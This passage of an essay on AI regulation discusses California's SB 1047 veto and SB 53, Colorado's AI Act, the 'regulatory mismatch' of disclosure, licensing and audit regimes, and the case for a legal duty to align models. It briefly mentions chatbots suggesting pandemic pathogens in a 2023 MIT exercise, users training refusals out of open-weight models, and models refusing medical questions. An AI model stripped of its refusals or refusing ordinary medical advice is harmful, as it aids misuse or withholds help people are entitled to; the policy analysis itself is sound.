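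Newsom's objection about scope belongs to a wider debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulating uses is often much more onerous than regulating models, although it sounds milder. None of Newsom's reasons favours evaluation over design, because they count against the bill's audits as much as against its duties before training. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also found the reasons hard to reconcile with the bill, which he read as mainly requiring developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choice.

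A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, regardless of how people use them. It doesn't ban risky releases or require audits, and its maximum fine is much lower. Newsom accepted the same kind of scope once the duties were lighter, so the weight of the duties and the companies' opposition to them probably mattered more than his veto message suggests. But the experts had reported in the meantime, so better evidence may also have persuaded him.

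### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, imposed a broad duty, but only concerning algorithmic discrimination. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, had to take reasonable care to protect people from it. Organisations using the systems also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. A company that followed the Act's detailed requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

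The law therefore named a value and made companies responsible for it, with assessments as supporting evidence. Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. He worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that the law regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, after developers and the organisations that use their systems failed to agree on who should be liable. In 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced the duty of care with narrower duties, mainly to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them and to explain unfavourable results.

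Colorado's experience counts against the idea that legislatures choose testing mainly to avoid choosing values. Its legislature had chosen a value that anti-discrimination law already protected. The dispute was about cost, liability and how a company could know that it had done enough. The state replaced both the duty of care and the impact assessments, a form of evaluation, with cheaper requirements for notice and explanation.

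In both states, a duty that could have made companies responsible for results was replaced by one that mostly requires disclosure. Neither state is an example of a government weighing evaluation against alignment and choosing evaluation. Industry opposition explains the change better than any technical difference between testing and training does.

### Each regulatory tool has its own mismatch

Guha and colleagues warn that regulation has its own "alignment problem". A rule can fail to reduce the harm it targets, which they call regulatory mismatch, or it can conflict with another value or goal. They find problems of both kinds in four popular proposals.

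| Tool | Why it may not reduce the risk | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It may require information that nobody can collect, and agencies may lack the experts to check it | It can burden some companies disproportionately |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not match the risk, and developers may evade them | It can undermine independent evaluation |
| Licensing | It is hard to write one standard for every use of a model | It may protect large companies from competition |
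| Auditing | Auditors lack uniform criteria and may depend on the companies they audit | Effective audits are expensive |

Guha and colleagues' main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia. If chatbots added so little to what was already public, restricting them would not have reduced the risk much, and controls on laboratories and suppliers might have worked better. That comparison is out of date because current models are far more capable, but a legislature still has to ask which control would reduce the risk most.

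A duty to align could fail to achieve its purpose too. A legislature might try to stop criminals from misusing open-weight models by requiring developers to train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads such a model can train the refusals away. The duty could also conflict with other goals. A model that refuses more medical questions might prevent some poisonings but leave other people without useful advice.

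Stanford HAI's brief on this research recommends that governments start with incident reporting and outside audits under public supervision. Both would let officials learn about the risks and check companies' claims without hiring many more staff. This is a better argument for evaluation than most, because it presents evaluation as a way to find out which further rules are worth having.

### The case for requiring alignment work anyway

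A test can reveal a bad tendency, but someone still has to correct it. Many of a model's dangerous abilities and tendencies come from its training and carry over into every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety training determine whether a model will produce these images, but people anywhere in the world may then use the model to make them. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so regulators usually can't enforce them until harm has occurred.

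A legal duty could also make companies look for solutions they would not otherwise pay for. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms sometimes miss improvements that would benefit both themselves and the public, because the search costs more than they expect to gain. Alignment research may be a good example, since much of the benefit of a safer training method goes to the public and to competitors who copy it.

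The usual objection to a duty to align is that early rules could lock in weak methods, and that safety staff would spend time documenting them instead of doing research. This is convincing against a statute that names a technique, but less so against one that sets a general goal and leaves the details to regulators.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes that governments first require frontier AI developers to follow broad safety principles under close supervision, then build their own expertise and introduce more specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a similar idea called meta-regulation, in which companies and regulators keep updating the required processes as they learn from experience.

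The opposite danger with flexible duties is that companies will comply only on paper. Privacy by design, a general design duty, has already proved hard to enforce before something goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires companies to write a plan for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry it out. If a duty to align had the same gap, developers could write impressive plans without changing their models. To avoid this, a legislature would have to require developers to follow their alignment plans, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks, and give inspectors access to the training records that show whether they did.
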